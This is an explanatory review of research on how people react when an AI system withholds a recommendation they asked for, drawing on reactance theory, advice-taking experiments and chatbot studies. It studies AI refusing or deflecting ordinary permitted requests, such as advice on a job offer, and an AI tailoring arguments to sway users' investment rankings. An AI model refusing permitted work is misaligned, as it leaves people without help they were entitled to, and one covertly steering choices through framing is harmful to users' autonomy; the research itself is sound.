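# How people react when an AI withholds the direct answer they asked for

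## What counts as a withheld answer, and how reactions to it are measured

An AI system withholds an answer when it could give the recommendation a person asked for but does not. It may decline the request, supply general information, or reply with a question instead.

Developers build systems that withhold direct answers for several reasons. They train language models, the programs behind chatbots, to refuse requests that look harmful. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Let Them Down Easy!* that the models refuse such requests whether or not the person means any harm. Developers also want models to decline when unsure, because they might otherwise give a plausible but false answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate true and false answers from an AI system, and 478 of them also rated refusals. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues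 (2026) note in *Is That Clear?* that assistants increasingly ask for details before they recommend anything, since requests tend to leave out what a good recommendation depends on.

Less is known about what the person does next. The evidence comes from social-psychology experiments on threats to freedom, which go back to the 1960s, from studies of how people use advice, and from recent tests with chatbots and AI tutors.

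### Five responses to one request

Take the request "Should I take the job in another city?" and suppose the user has already described the job. A chatbot could respond in any of these ways:

- A recommendation: "Take it. The raise more than covers the higher rent, and you have outgrown your present job."
- A refusal: "I can't advise you on whether to take a job."
- A partial answer: "People who move for work usually weigh the salary against rent, distance from family and the chance of promotion."
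- A reflective question: "Which would you regret more in five years, having gone or having stayed?"
- A clarifying question: "How long is the contract, and would anyone be moving with you?"

Only the recommendation gives the user what they asked for. In a refusal, the system openly declines to answer, with or without a reason. A partial answer gives general information but not the specific recommendation. A reflective question is meant to make the user reason about the decision, while a clarifying question is used to collect the user's needs or preferences before the system answers. Both are deflections, which replace the answer without openly declining to give it.

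Clarifying and reflective questions look similar on the screen but differ in what follows. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment on clarifying questions, an assistant asked, for instance, whether the user would install a new smart lock themselves or have someone else do it, then gave a recommendation that took the reply into account. Zheng and colleagues distinguish such questions from ones that prompt the user to reason. A clarifying question therefore withholds the answer only for a minute or so, unless the chatbot keeps asking. After a reflective question, the recommendation may never come, and the user can't be sure at the time whether it will.

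Researchers who classify chatbot refusals define "partial compliance" differently, so the figures for it in the two papers discussed here are not comparable. Zheng, Hu and colleagues tested a direct refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer related topic, partial compliance and full compliance. By partial compliance they mean general, deliberately vague information with no sign of refusing, which is close to a partial answer. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the term for a response that gives a recognisable part of what was requested. By their rules, the list of considerations about moving would probably count as non-compliance with other information attached, since it contains no part of a recommendation.

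Li and colleagues also judge a response by whether it contains an answer, regardless of any stated refusal or promise to answer. That rule suits personal advice well because a reply such as "I can't tell you what to do, but I'd take it" is still a recommendation.

Li and colleagues used 200 harmful prompts, Zheng, Hu and colleagues used queries that could be innocent or malicious, and Nahar and colleagues used general-knowledge questions with known answers. The job question is neither dangerous nor factual, so a user has less reason to expect a refusal and may react differently to one.

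### Three things the user may do

When an AI withholds an answer, the user may comply, disengage or substitute. Users comply when they do what the response suggests, such as answering the question about regret, giving the length of the contract, or seeing a careers adviser if the chatbot proposed one. (Papers on refusals often use "comply" to describe the model, but here it refers only to users.) Users disengage when they drop the question or use the system less from then on. They substitute when they take the same question to another source, such as a second chatbot, a forum or a friend, which may be less careful than the first.

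One person can show all three reactions within ten minutes, for example by answering two clarifying questions, losing patience at the third, opening a different chatbot and then giving up there as well. A researcher who stops recording after the first reply would count that person as complying. Li and colleagues mention a fourth reaction, in which users rephrase the request and try the same system again. Rephrasing usually only delays the other three.

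### Reactance

One explanation for why a user might resist is reactance, the unpleasant motivation to restore a freedom that a person feels someone has threatened or removed. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966, and the handbook chapter *Freedom and Reactance to Autonomy Threat* traces it to two assumptions. The first is that people believe they are free to do certain things, and the second is that a threat to one of those freedoms often motivates them to restore it, even if they didn't want it very much. For example, someone with little wish to move may still bristle when a friend forbids it.

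*Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* (Hachaturyan, Adam and colleagues, 2021) describes reactance theory in four steps. A person knows they have a freedom, some pressure makes it hard to use, they feel motivated to get it back, and they may restore it directly by doing the forbidden thing.

A recommendation such as "Take it" threatens the freedom to choose between two cities, whereas a refusal such as "I can't advise you" leaves that choice alone but blocks the freedom to get advice from this source. The direct way to restore the blocked freedom is to get the recommendation anyway, by rephrasing the request or asking elsewhere. So if refusals do arouse reactance, in theory people should be more likely to try one of these than to give up. Linguists who study politeness take a similar view of refusals between people. As Li and colleagues summarise it, a refusal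 threatens the asker's wish to be thought well of and their wish to act unhindered.

Reactance is a motive and can't be observed directly, so researchers ask people about its signs, chiefly anger and negative thoughts. Hachaturyan and colleagues showed 4,013 adults in the United Kingdom a short animated film about added sugar, sunscreen or earthquakes. Viewers then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four statements covered anger, such as "This message makes me feel irritated", and three covered whether the viewer's thoughts had been mostly unfavourable, negative or bad. The reactance score is the average of these seven ratings. Four more statements, such as "The message tried to make a decision for me", measured the perceived threat to freedom, which in the theory is a cause of reactance, not part of it.

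The sugar films scored 1.99 on average, the sunscreen film 1.76 and the earthquake film 1.56. A rating of 2 means "disagree", so even the typical viewer of a sugar film disagreed that it had annoyed them. "More reactance" in such a study usually means that viewers disagreed less strongly that they were annoyed, and rarely that they were very angry. The earthquake film recommended nothing and still scored above the minimum, so a reactance score means little without a comparison group.

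*When Visual Communication Backfires*, a study of campaign images, used a variant of this method. Participants rated their anger and then typed whatever had gone through their minds, and two coders sorted the thoughts. The questionnaire scales can also measure reactions to machines. In *Don’t touch that dial*, participants judged a smart thermostat that changes its own settings. They reported more negative thoughts (2.83 against 2.44) and more anger (1.77 against 1.49) when the thermostat gave no reason for a change than when it gave one.

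Questionnaires can detect reactions that observing behavior misses. A person can restore a freedom indirectly, by thinking less of whoever applied the pressure or by exercising some other freedom. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* makes this point about robots that direct people. Someone may follow a robot's cue and resent it, but an observer would record only compliance. The framework therefore pairs observation with questions wherever possible.

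### How far advice moves a judgement

Reactance scores describe how a response feels. Psychologists use judge-advisor studies to measure how much an advisor influences a person's final judgement. The person makes a judgement, receives advice and may then revise the judgement. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) lists typical tasks, such as estimating the year the Suez Canal opened or a stranger's weight from a photograph. In more recent versions, the advisor is an AI system.

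The usual result is the weight of advice, the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the user rates the case for taking the job at 40 out of 100, the chatbot rates it at 60, and the user then settles on 48. The weight is (48 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 8/20 = 0.4, meaning the user moved two fifths of the way to the chatbot's rating. A weight of 0 means the user ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the user adopted it in full. The weight would also be 0.4 if the chatbot had said 20 and the user had settled on 32, because direction doesn't matter. Averages near 0.3 are typical, so people usually stay closer to their own opinion than to the advice.

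However, an average weight can mislead. If the advice is 60, ten users who all move from 40 to 48 have a mean weight of 0.4. The mean is also 0.4 in a group where four users move from 40 to 60 and six stay at 40, even though none of them compromised. Love and colleagues describe earlier work by Soll and Larrick, who plotted the individual weights and found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1.

How researchers handle weights below 0 or above 1 is more relevant to reactance. If the chatbot's advice is 60 and the user lowers their estimate from 40 to 36, the weight is −0.2 because the user has moved away from the advice. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, asked people to estimate the number of coins in a glass. In their first experiment, 2.67% of the weights fell outside the range from 0 to 1, and they followed common practice by replacing each with 0 or 1, whichever was nearer.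 With so few cases, this hardly changes the average. But strong reactance should produce negative weights, and replacing them with 0 makes users who moved away from the advice look the same as users who ignored it.

The formula also fails when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, which compared patients with schizophrenia and a control group, excluded the 2.33% of answers where this happened, since it was impossible to tell whether the person had kept their own view or accepted the advisor's.

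### Measures for when there is no advice

When a system withholds an answer, it gives no advice for the user to move toward, so the weight of advice is always undefined. Recording it as 0 would be a mistake, because 0 describes someone who heard the advice and ignored it.

The first estimate is often missing as well, because people outside the laboratory tend to ask the AI first. Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, studied 315 conversations between students and ChatGPT during university quizzes, and argue that a learner may have no initial decision to compare with. In experiments, participants usually do record one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI, and in 20 of them participants gave a first decision before they saw the AI's.

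Researchers therefore turn to other measures of reliance, which is how far a user's decision follows the AI's output:

| Measure | How researchers calculate it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Share of final decisions that match the AI's recommendation | A recommendation |
| Switching rate | Among cases where the user first disagreed with the AI, the share in which the user changed to its recommendation | A first decision and a recommendation |
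| Unchanged acceptance | Share of AI responses that the user keeps as they are | A complete response |
| Accuracy when the AI is wrong | Share of correct final decisions among cases where the AI's advice was wrong | Wrong advice and a known right answer |

Agreement and switching rates can differ widely for the same behaviour. Suppose a user makes 100 yes-or-no decisions, already agrees with the AI on 70 and keeps those answers, then switches to the AI's answer on 12 of the other 30. The agreement rate is 82%, but 70 of those 82 agreements would have happened without the AI. The switching rate, which covers only the 30 initial disagreements, is 40%. Neither rate shows whether the user was right to follow the AI, so researchers look at cases where the AI is wrong. Following it in those cases is overreliance, which 13 of the 22 experiments in the review measured.

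Whether people accept a response unchanged is a suitable measure for chatbots, whose responses run to several paragraphs. In the clarifying-question experiment, participants marked the paragraphs they wanted changed or chose "The AI response is already good and I'll use it." The researchers had planted an error in two of every three responses, such as a two-week delivery time for a lock that the user needed within one week. People also ask for changes as a matter of taste, so the researchers read the written requests to identify which ones showed vigilance. They also did not treat every acceptance as overreliance.

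All four measures need the system to answer eventually, so they suit clarifying questions. After a refusal, or a reflective question in place of a verdict, the user has no answer to match, switch to or accept. Researchers can still compare groups. If a user goes from 40 to 48 after the question about regret, those 8 points might come from the question or from another minute's thought, and only a control group that had the minute without the question would show which. Researchers can also compare the accuracy of the groups' final decisions when the problem has a right answer, but the job question doesn't have one.

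### What people say and what they do

Most studies of withheld answers measure only what people say. Nahar and colleagues showed each participant 18 preselected questions with prepared responses and asked for satisfaction ratings from 1 to 5. At the end, participants also rated their intention to use the system in future. The researchers averaged this rating with ratings on twelve adjectives, such as "likable" and "efficient", so the main results do not show intention to use the system separately. The researchers left the effects of refusals on later behaviour to future work.

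In the refusal experiment by Zheng and colleagues, 480 people rated their frustration, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again on seven-point scales. The researchers also gave each person a motive for asking. One was to imagine being a humorist collecting old jokes for a coffee-table book. Participants therefore lost nothing when the chatbot refused, and they had no way to take the question elsewhere. Such ratings are decent evidence that a refusal annoys people, but weak evidence about whether they would leave.

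Evidence on how well ratings predict behaviour is mixed. Love and colleagues cite one study in which self-reported trust in a machine closely tracked people's use of it, and others in which the two diverged, including a chatbot experiment whose investigators coined the term "trust reliance paradox". Raees and Papangelis make the stronger claim that ratings capture perception and do not establish reliance.

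In their clarifying-question experiment, Zheng and colleagues recorded both self-reports and behavior. Of their 180 participants, 143 said that in daily life they always or often compared options and checked details when working with AI. Yet when the assistant responded without asking anything, participants accepted 39% of the faulty responses unchanged. Later the researchers explained each planted error and asked whether the participant had noticed it. In 24% of the cases where participants said yes, they had left the faulty paragraph as it was. They may have seen the error and let it pass, or they may have misremembered, and their answers don't show which.

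Disengagement is hard to detect in a paid online experiment because participants who leave lose their fee. Researchers instead look for signs of reduced effort. Zheng and colleagues, for example, logged how many seconds people spent on each response and how often they opened its sources. Field studies can also record people who never use the system. In the university quizzes, 34 of the 216 students assigned to use ChatGPT never tried it on any problem, although it had not refused them an answer. Substitution is even harder to observe because people turn to another website or ask someone in person, and the first system's logs show only that they stopped typing.

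## Experiments on unwanted recommendations, banned products and censored messages

Researchers have mostly tested reactance theory by pressuring people with forceful messages and unwelcome advice. Withholding a recommendation is more like removing an option, which fewer experiments have tested.

### What counts as a freedom, and what makes its loss provoke people

According to the handbook chapter *Don't Tread on Me: Freedom and Reactance to Autonomy Threat* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026), a person has a freedom in Brehm's sense only if they are aware of it and feel able to exercise it. Buying a certain detergent or hearing a certain speech can be such a freedom. By that standard, someone who has consulted a chatbot about every big purchase for a year has a freedom to lose when it won't advise on a job offer, while someone who never expected such advice does not.

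A ban eliminates a freedom by making the behaviour impossible, while pressure, such as a friend's insistence, only threatens that freedom. An AI's refusal to answer is closer to a ban, but it blocks advice from only one source.

Brehm expected more reactance when the lost freedom was attractive, when it made up a larger share of the person's freedoms, and when nothing else would meet the same need. For example, taking away a dish should provoke more reactance in someone with no other food than in someone with plenty. Reactance should also rise when the threat is severe, seems aimed at the person, or seems intended to persuade them. Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, contrast an order from a superior with a shop that has run out of a flavour of ice cream. Several experiments support the effect of severity, but Rosenberg and colleagues cite only one study that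 supports the prediction about shares and one that contradicts it. They also note that researchers have hardly tested whether having a substitute reduces reactance. This gap matters for chatbots because most users can ask elsewhere.

Some people respond to a restriction by doing what was forbidden, as underage college students did when they drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21. Others watch or encourage people who do the forbidden thing, want it more than before, or turn against whoever imposed the restriction. After a refusal, a chatbot user might likewise feel that only a direct answer is acceptable, or decide that the chatbot is useless.

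If every attempt to restore a freedom fails, reactance can turn into something like learned helplessness, in which people accept the loss. People tend to be more motivated to restore a freedom when doing so seems moderately difficult than when it seems impossible. Under the theory, then, whether users look for a substitute or give up should depend on whether they think an answer is still available somewhere.

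People who feel unsure may not react much. Rosenberg and Siegel found in 2021 that a controlling message provoked the most reactance in participants who already felt safe and certain. Among those who felt uncertain, controlling and supportive messages had the same effect. People who ask for advice are often unsure, so they might react less to a refusal, although doubt about one decision is milder than general insecurity.

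### Advice that nobody asked for

Fitzsimons and Lehmann gave students advice that contradicted an opinion the students had probably just formed. In the first of four experiments, 130 students read about four granola bars. Bar C scored 9 out of 10 for taste and had 220 calories, so it was better than bar B (8 and 365) on both counts. Bar A had fewer calories than C but tasted worse, and nearly everyone chose A or C. Before choosing, each student read a strong recommendation for or against B or C. The recommendation came from either the magazine *Health and Fitness* or a shopper at a taste test in a mall.

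When the magazine advised against C, 93% of students chose it, compared with 71% when the magazine recommended it. Praise for the inferior bar B also made students more likely to choose C. The shopper's opinion made no significant difference, so students were reacting to a source they took seriously, not just to being contradicted.

The second experiment tested whether the choice had to be real. Half of the 90 students read that, if the company drew their name, they would receive the bars they had chosen, and the other half that they would receive a bar picked at random. In the third and fourth experiments, with 119 and 99 students, a questionnaire separated people who were more and less prone to reactance. It included statements such as "I become angry when my freedom of choice is restricted." The fourth experiment replaced granola bars with small cars and the health magazine with *Car and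 Driver*. The table gives the share of students who chose the attractive option:

| Product and group | Advised to choose it | Advised against it |
|---|---|---|
| Granola bar, advice from the magazine | 71% | 93% |
| Granola bar, advice from the shopper | 60% | 59% |
| Granola bar, choice affects what the student may receive | 65% | 95% |
| Granola bar, choice affects nothing | 75% | 44% |
| Granola bar, student more prone to reactance | 53% | 79% |
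| Granola bar, student less prone to reactance | 63% | 36% |
| Car, student more prone to reactance | 47% | 92% |
| Car, student less prone to reactance | 53% | about 52% |

Students defied the magazine when they might get what they chose, and followed it when their choice had no effect. Those who defied it found the decision harder and less satisfying, but were more confident than any other group that they had chosen correctly. If reactance depends on the choice having real consequences, people who only imagine needing an answer, such as the participants who played a humorist, may react less to a refusal than real users would.

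The percentages come from small groups of at most a few dozen students. Every group received a recommendation, so the closest thing to a baseline is the roughly 60% who picked C after hearing from the shopper. The students filled in the reactance questionnaire after choosing, and those who had just defied the magazine may have been more likely to describe themselves as defiant.

The students also had not asked for advice, which matters more for chatbots. *The contextual effects of advice solicitation on advice outcomes*, a study of face threats and reactance, found that people rated unsolicited advice as less useful than advice they had asked for and were less likely to follow it. A user who asks about the job and hears "Take it" has invited the recommendation, so it should provoke less reactance than the magazine did. Fitzsimons and Lehmann suggest that a retailer may do better to make no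 recommendation than to recommend against a customer's favourite. This is a point in favour of withholding a verdict, since users can't be provoked into doing the opposite of advice they never hear.

A chatbot can provoke the same kind of resistance as a magazine. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 people to imagine they had resolved to do something sensible, such as eating better after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. The participants then told a chatbot they planned to do the opposite, and it corrected them in one of three styles. The direct version told them what not to do and what to do instead. The polite version made a tentative suggestion, often as a question. In the "verbal leakage" version, the chatbot seemed to let its disapproval slip before correcting itself, as in "Oh, you're going for something that might not... uh, support a balanced lifestyle."

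| Reaction | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger (1 to 7) | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Perceived threat to freedom (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness (1 to 7) | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Responses describing an intention to change the plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |
| Responses describing no effect on the plan | 52% | 27% | 40% |

Some participants explicitly described a backlash. One who had heard from the direct chatbot wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm", despite knowing it was right. But even the direct chatbot made few people angry, since its average anger rating was well below the midpoint of 4. The polite one bored some participants, who called it generic or bland. The percentages come from one researcher's coding of written answers about an imagined plan, so they show what people thought they would do. The polite chatbot was still recommending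 a lighter meal when it asked "have you considered" one. Its success suggests that people resist a recommendation less when it is phrased as a question, but it doesn't show how they respond to a question that replaces the recommendation.

Li and Shi (2026), in *Message effects on psychological reactance*, combined 33 studies containing 146 effects to estimate how much forceful language matters in general. Forceful language raised reactance compared with milder language (r = .20, where r is a correlation from −1 to 1). If one person were drawn at random from each group, the one who had seen the forceful message would have the higher reactance score about 61% of the time, against 50% if wording made no difference. Angrier people were less persuaded (r = −.23), as were people with more negative thoughts (r = −.18). Since forceful language also raised anger (r = .21), a rough estimate of how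 much it reduces persuasion through anger is .21 × −.23, or about −.05. This may be an overestimate, since some people were probably angry because they already disagreed. The change from 44% to 95% in the granola experiment is far larger than one would expect from these averages.

### Products and messages that people could no longer have

Early experiments by Brehm and colleagues in 1966 and Grabitz-Gniech in 1971 reduced students' choice of records or paintings, and both found signs of reactance. Mazis (1975), in *Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory*, objected that none of the students had lost an important freedom and that they might have responded as they thought the experimenter wanted. Mazis instead studied a real ban. On 1 January 1972, Dade County, Florida, which includes Miami, prohibited the sale, possession and use of laundry detergents containing phosphates,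 which pollute water.

Seven to nine weeks later, interviewers asked 76 women in Miami and 45 in Tampa, where phosphates were still legal, to rate the phosphate detergent they had used most in the previous six months. The Miami women rated it higher on all seven qualities, including stain removal (8.00 against 6.96 on an 11-point scale). They were also less supportive of laws against phosphates. Reactance would explain this, but Mazis acknowledged that using a weaker detergent for several weeks could also make the old one look better.

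Mazis therefore put more weight on a comparison within Miami. One manufacturer had quickly reformulated all its brands, so 23 of the women could keep buying a familiar name, while 44 had to change brands. Both groups were now using detergent without phosphates, and they rated their old detergents almost equally. But the women who had changed brands rated the new product lower (6.14 against 7.41 for stain removal), and 71% of them thought it cost more to use, compared with 30% of the others. They expressed their resentment mainly by criticizing the replacement. The women were not randomly assigned to switch, and people may distrust an unfamiliar brand anyway, but Mazis found no significant differences between the ratings of the new brands.

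A chatbot that withholds an answer offers a list of general considerations or a question about regret instead. A user might find that question helpful if a friend raised it over dinner, but worthless if it replaced the recommendation they had asked for. In Miami, the replacement was another detergent, and some households avoided it by hoarding the old one before the ban or smuggling it in from nearby counties.

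In research by Fitzsimons that Fitzsimons and Lehmann summarise, finding a favourite product out of stock raised shoppers' likelihood of switching stores on their next visit by 53%. The likelihood still rose by 24% when the missing product was the last one they would have considered. Not all of this was reactance, because people have a practical reason to avoid a shop with empty shelves. The larger effect for favourites fits reactance theory, but shoppers also had more to gain by finding their favourites elsewhere.

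Censorship is a closer parallel because it removes information. In 1973, Worchel and Arnold led students to expect a speech on an issue they were neutral about, then told some of them that a group had censored it. *The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change* (Worchel, Arnold and Baker, 1975) reports that these students became keener to hear the speech and moved toward its position without hearing it, whether or not they liked the censoring group. If they had only been siding with people they liked, censorship by a group they liked would have moved them away from the speech's position.

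When the experimenter announced that he would override the censor and play the speech anyway, students did side with a popular censor, and they wanted to hear the speech less than students who knew nothing of any censorship. Restoring their freedom to hear it had apparently removed the reactance.

In their own experiment, Worchel and colleagues told students that a group had blocked a speech in favour of either mixed dormitories, which most students supported, or keeping police off campus, which most opposed. The censor was either the YM-YWCA, which students liked, or the John Birch Society, a right-wing group they disliked. Some students also heard that the group had just finished a two-year study of the subject. Altogether 194 students took part.

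In seven of the eight combinations, censorship made students keener to hear the speech. On a scale from 1 (very keen) to 21 (hardly keen at all), students who still expected to hear the dormitory speech averaged 10.46, while those for whom it was censored averaged between 4.9 and 5.9. Views on campus police also moved closer to the speech's position, from 16.44 out of 21, a clear disagreement, to between 10.95 and 12.42 in three of the four censored groups. The YM-YWCA became less popular in every case but one.

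The exception was students who liked the censor, considered it an expert, and disagreed with the speech it blocked. They became less keen to hear the speech and kept their opinion. A trusted chatbot that withholds a recommendation is unlikely to get the same acceptance, because people who ask for a recommendation usually want it.

Worchel and colleagues concluded that giving reasons would not help a censor, since students in the exceptional group did not rate the YM-YWCA's reason any higher than other students did. This is weak evidence, because the experiment did not compare good reasons with bad ones, and the story about the two-year study already included a reason, which was that the censoring group wanted to block the speech only until the study's results were ready.

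### Whether a withheld answer threatens a freedom

In the experiments with granola bars, cars and imagined burgers, someone argued against what the participant wanted. A refusal doesn't push the user toward either city, so those experiments do not apply to it directly. The detergent ban and the censored speeches are more relevant, but only for users who felt entitled to the answer.

Many users probably expect an AI assistant to give a direct answer. Assistants readily recommend films, laptops and restaurants, so a refusal to do the same about a job can seem arbitrary. People also differ in how much they want a definite answer, and this affected how participants judged systems that refused in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues. A user who never thought a program should settle such matters has lost no freedom in Brehm's sense, and may only be disappointed.

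Disappointed users may also ask another chatbot simply because they still need an answer, or because they take the refusal as a sign that the first one is incompetent. Switching chatbots is therefore poor evidence of reactance on its own. Better evidence would be that people who were refused a recommendation want it more than similar people who met no refusal, which is the comparison the censorship experiments made. Cognitive dissonance theory predicts the reverse. According to the encyclopedia entry *Reactance Theory*, it implies that people will belittle what they can't have, as in the fable of the sour grapes. A user who does that would decide that the chatbot's opinion was never worth having and drop the question.

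If Brehm was right that a loss matters less when something else meets the same need, a user with three other chatbots on their phone should hardly mind a refusal. That user can also switch most easily, so switching may be most common where reactance is weakest. Someone with a single assistant, chosen by an employer or a school, has more reason to resent a refusal and fewer ways to act on that resentment. Natural experiments on blocked services can show where people go, but explaining why they go there requires other evidence.

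The censorship experiments also differ from a typical refusal because the students knew which side the speech would take, so they could shift their views toward it. A user who reads "I can't advise you on whether to take a job" can't tell which way the advice would have gone. Reactance might make that user want advice more and like the chatbot less, but it gives them no reason to favour either choice. If the refusal reveals a verdict, as in "I can't encourage anyone to leave their family for money", the user knows what the chatbot disapproves of, and reactance should make taking the job more attractive.

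Reflective questions may also put some pressure on the user. The review *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists the freedom to avoid committing to any position among the freedoms that people defend. Someone who hoped to hear an opinion before forming one may feel cornered by "Which would you regret more?", because answering means starting to take a side. In that case, the question threatens this freedom as well as withholding the answer.

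### What should make reactance stronger or weaker

A moralising reason is probably the worst thing an AI can add to a refusal, because the AI then reveals a verdict and presses the user to accept it, and the reason seems aimed at them personally. One participant in the experiment by Cox and colleagues complained about the chatbot's remarks on buying a television: "I did not need a lesson on spending".

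Ordering a user to see a professional has a similar fault, because the user gets an instruction instead of the answer. In reactance experiments, researchers typically make a message controlling with words such as "must" and "should", and milder with "perhaps" or "maybe". Rosenberg and colleagues also describe a study in which messages about preventing cancer aroused less reactance when they offered two options, sunscreen or protective clothing, than when they offered one. By the same logic, users should be more likely to follow "A careers adviser might help, or a friend who has made a similar move" than "You must speak to a careers adviser."

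Withdrawing an answer the chatbot used to give should provoke more reactance than never giving it, because users know from experience that they could get it. This could happen after a software update, or within one conversation if the chatbot comments freely on the salary and the rent but then declines to give a verdict. Repeated refusals may increase reactance further. Siegel and Rosenberg have proposed a "reactive spiral", in which one threat to freedom makes people more sensitive to the next if it follows soon enough.

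Telling users at the outset that the system does not give verdicts should reduce reactance, because they will have less reason to expect one. Clearly promising to give the recommendation after they answer a question or two should also reduce it. This resembles the announcement that the censored speech would be played after all. The promise would suit clarifying questions better than reflective ones.

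Some common ways of softening a message may work less well on refusals. Adding "The choice is yours" can reduce reactance to a forceful health message, which puts that choice in doubt. A user who asked for help with a decision already knows that it is theirs, and would find it more useful to be told where else to ask. Cox and colleagues cite research by Johnson and others which found that when people refused a friend's request with words such as "can", "may" and "could", the friend thought the refusal was polite but did not necessarily stop asking.

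## How much weight people give to advice they asked for

A chatbot that withholds a recommendation changes the user's decision only if the user would have at least partly followed it. Judge-advisor studies show how much people usually follow advice, but in most of these studies participants receive the advice without asking for it.

### People favour their first estimate

People often stay closer to their own opinion than to the advice they receive, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured this in three studies and tested in a fourth how much people would pay for advice. Participants could tell good advice from poor advice but discounted both. Advisers seemed to lose a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

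Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students to date 15 historical events, then showed them another student's guess for each and let them revise. The students earned a bonus for accuracy. Their advisers were about as accurate as they were, so moving roughly halfway toward the advice would have been sensible, but on average they moved only 27% of the way (a weight of advice of 0.27). At that weight, a student who dated the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and then saw the guess 1830 would move to about 1885. The halfway point, about 1868, is much closer to the true date of 1869.

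Even this limited use of advice cut the average error from 56 years to 45. Yaniv calculated that giving the advice more weight would have reduced the error only slightly further, so most of the benefit came from considering a second opinion at all.

Yaniv argues that people give their own opinion more weight than advice because they know the reasons for their opinion but not the adviser's reasons. People who know more about a subject can think of more reasons for their opinion, so advice should change their estimates less. Students whose first estimates were more accurate did give advice less weight (0.20) than the others (0.33).

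Across 129 samples with 17,296 participants, people give advice an average weight of 0.39. The average is 0.48 when they have grounds to think the advice is good, for example because an expert gave it. When they know nothing about the adviser's quality, they give the advice more weight on uncertain questions and matters of opinion (0.55) than on questions with a definite answer (0.35). A recommendation about a job might therefore carry more weight than a guess about the Suez Canal. However, these figures all come from numerical estimates, so they may not apply to advice such as "Take it."

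The difference matters for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to take a job, because a partial shift towards the advice may only make the user more or less confident in the same choice. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 judgements from 49 studies and separated those in which people declined the advice, adopted it in full or compromised. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined more often than they compromised.

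Unlike these participants, chatbot users often ask before they have formed an opinion. Yaniv (2012) tested this situation by asking people to estimate the calories in foods using other people's estimates. Some could first form their own estimate, while others, in a "blindfold" condition, could not. The blindfolded participants were more accurate because they weighed the opinions without bias, whereas the others clung to their first estimate. The blindfolded participants were also less confident and did not realise they had an advantage. Someone who asks a chatbot about the job before thinking it over may also be easier to influence than the average of 0.39 implies.

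### Paid and requested advice

In *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?*, Gino (2008) offered 73 students other students' guesses about the dates of events in American history. The guesses were free for one set of fifteen questions and cost $4 for another. Students earned 40 cents for each final estimate within ten years of the right date, so the paid advice covered its cost only if it brought at least ten more of the fifteen estimates within that range.

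Students gave the advice more weight when they had paid for it, although its quality was the same. People who choose to buy advice may already value it, so in a second experiment Gino removed the choice and gave everyone free advice for some questions and paid advice for others. The effect appeared again. In the last experiment, according to The Psychologist, students gave even more weight to more expensive advice. Gino attributes the effect to the sunk cost fallacy, in which people keep using something to justify having paid for it.

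These results should be treated with caution because Harvard University revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an inquiry found misconduct in four other papers. Gino denies the misconduct. *Living #136*, a Many Co-Authors web page about the origin of this paper's data, has no comment from Gino. Two earlier studies that Gino describes, by Sniezek and colleagues and by Patt and colleagues, also found that people used advice more when they had committed money to it. The advisers in those studies were experts, so participants may have taken the payment as a sign of quality.

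In *Ignoring Good Advice* (Ronayne and Sgroi, 2018), 1,503 people could submit either their own score on a task or the score of an adviser who had done better. About a quarter of the time, people submitted their own score and earned less as a result. They were less likely to use an adviser who was relatively highly paid, and Ronayne and Sgroi attribute part of the pattern to envy.

It is less clear whether asking for advice makes people follow it more. Studies that let participants choose whether to see advice have found no reliable difference in how much weight they give it, but these studies make up fewer than 5% of the total. In ordinary life, people who ask are probably less sure of themselves or know less about the subject, and Yaniv's results suggest that such people move further toward the advice. Advice would then have more influence on people who ask for it, even if asking itself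 had no effect.

### Advice from algorithms and language models

In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported that people moved further toward the same numerical advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. They called this "algorithm appreciation", in contrast to earlier findings that people avoid algorithms. In Gunaratne, Zalmanson and Nov's *The Persuasive Power of Algorithmic and Crowdsourced Advice*, users of an online retirement saving system followed advice more closely when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm rather than a crowd. Neither paper tested a chatbot that could argue for its advice.

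In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks as long-term investments, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. Before the discussion, the researchers assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings to argue for, regardless of the participant's own. The market data supported several rankings, so there was no single correct answer, as with a decision about a job.

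For half the participants, the AI framed its arguments to fit their circumstances and values. It used the same evidence and recommended a ranking in the same way as for the other half. Of the participants who received adapted arguments, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others, and their odds of a larger move toward the AI's ranking were roughly twice as high. Adapting the AI's conversational style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect on rankings.

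Participants who heard the tailored arguments felt more influenced but did not rate the AI as more correct, intelligent or trustworthy. Satisfaction ratings alone would therefore not have shown the large difference in influence. If framing can influence people this much while the recommendation stays the same, an AI that withholds its recommendation but still chooses which facts to stress may keep some of its influence.

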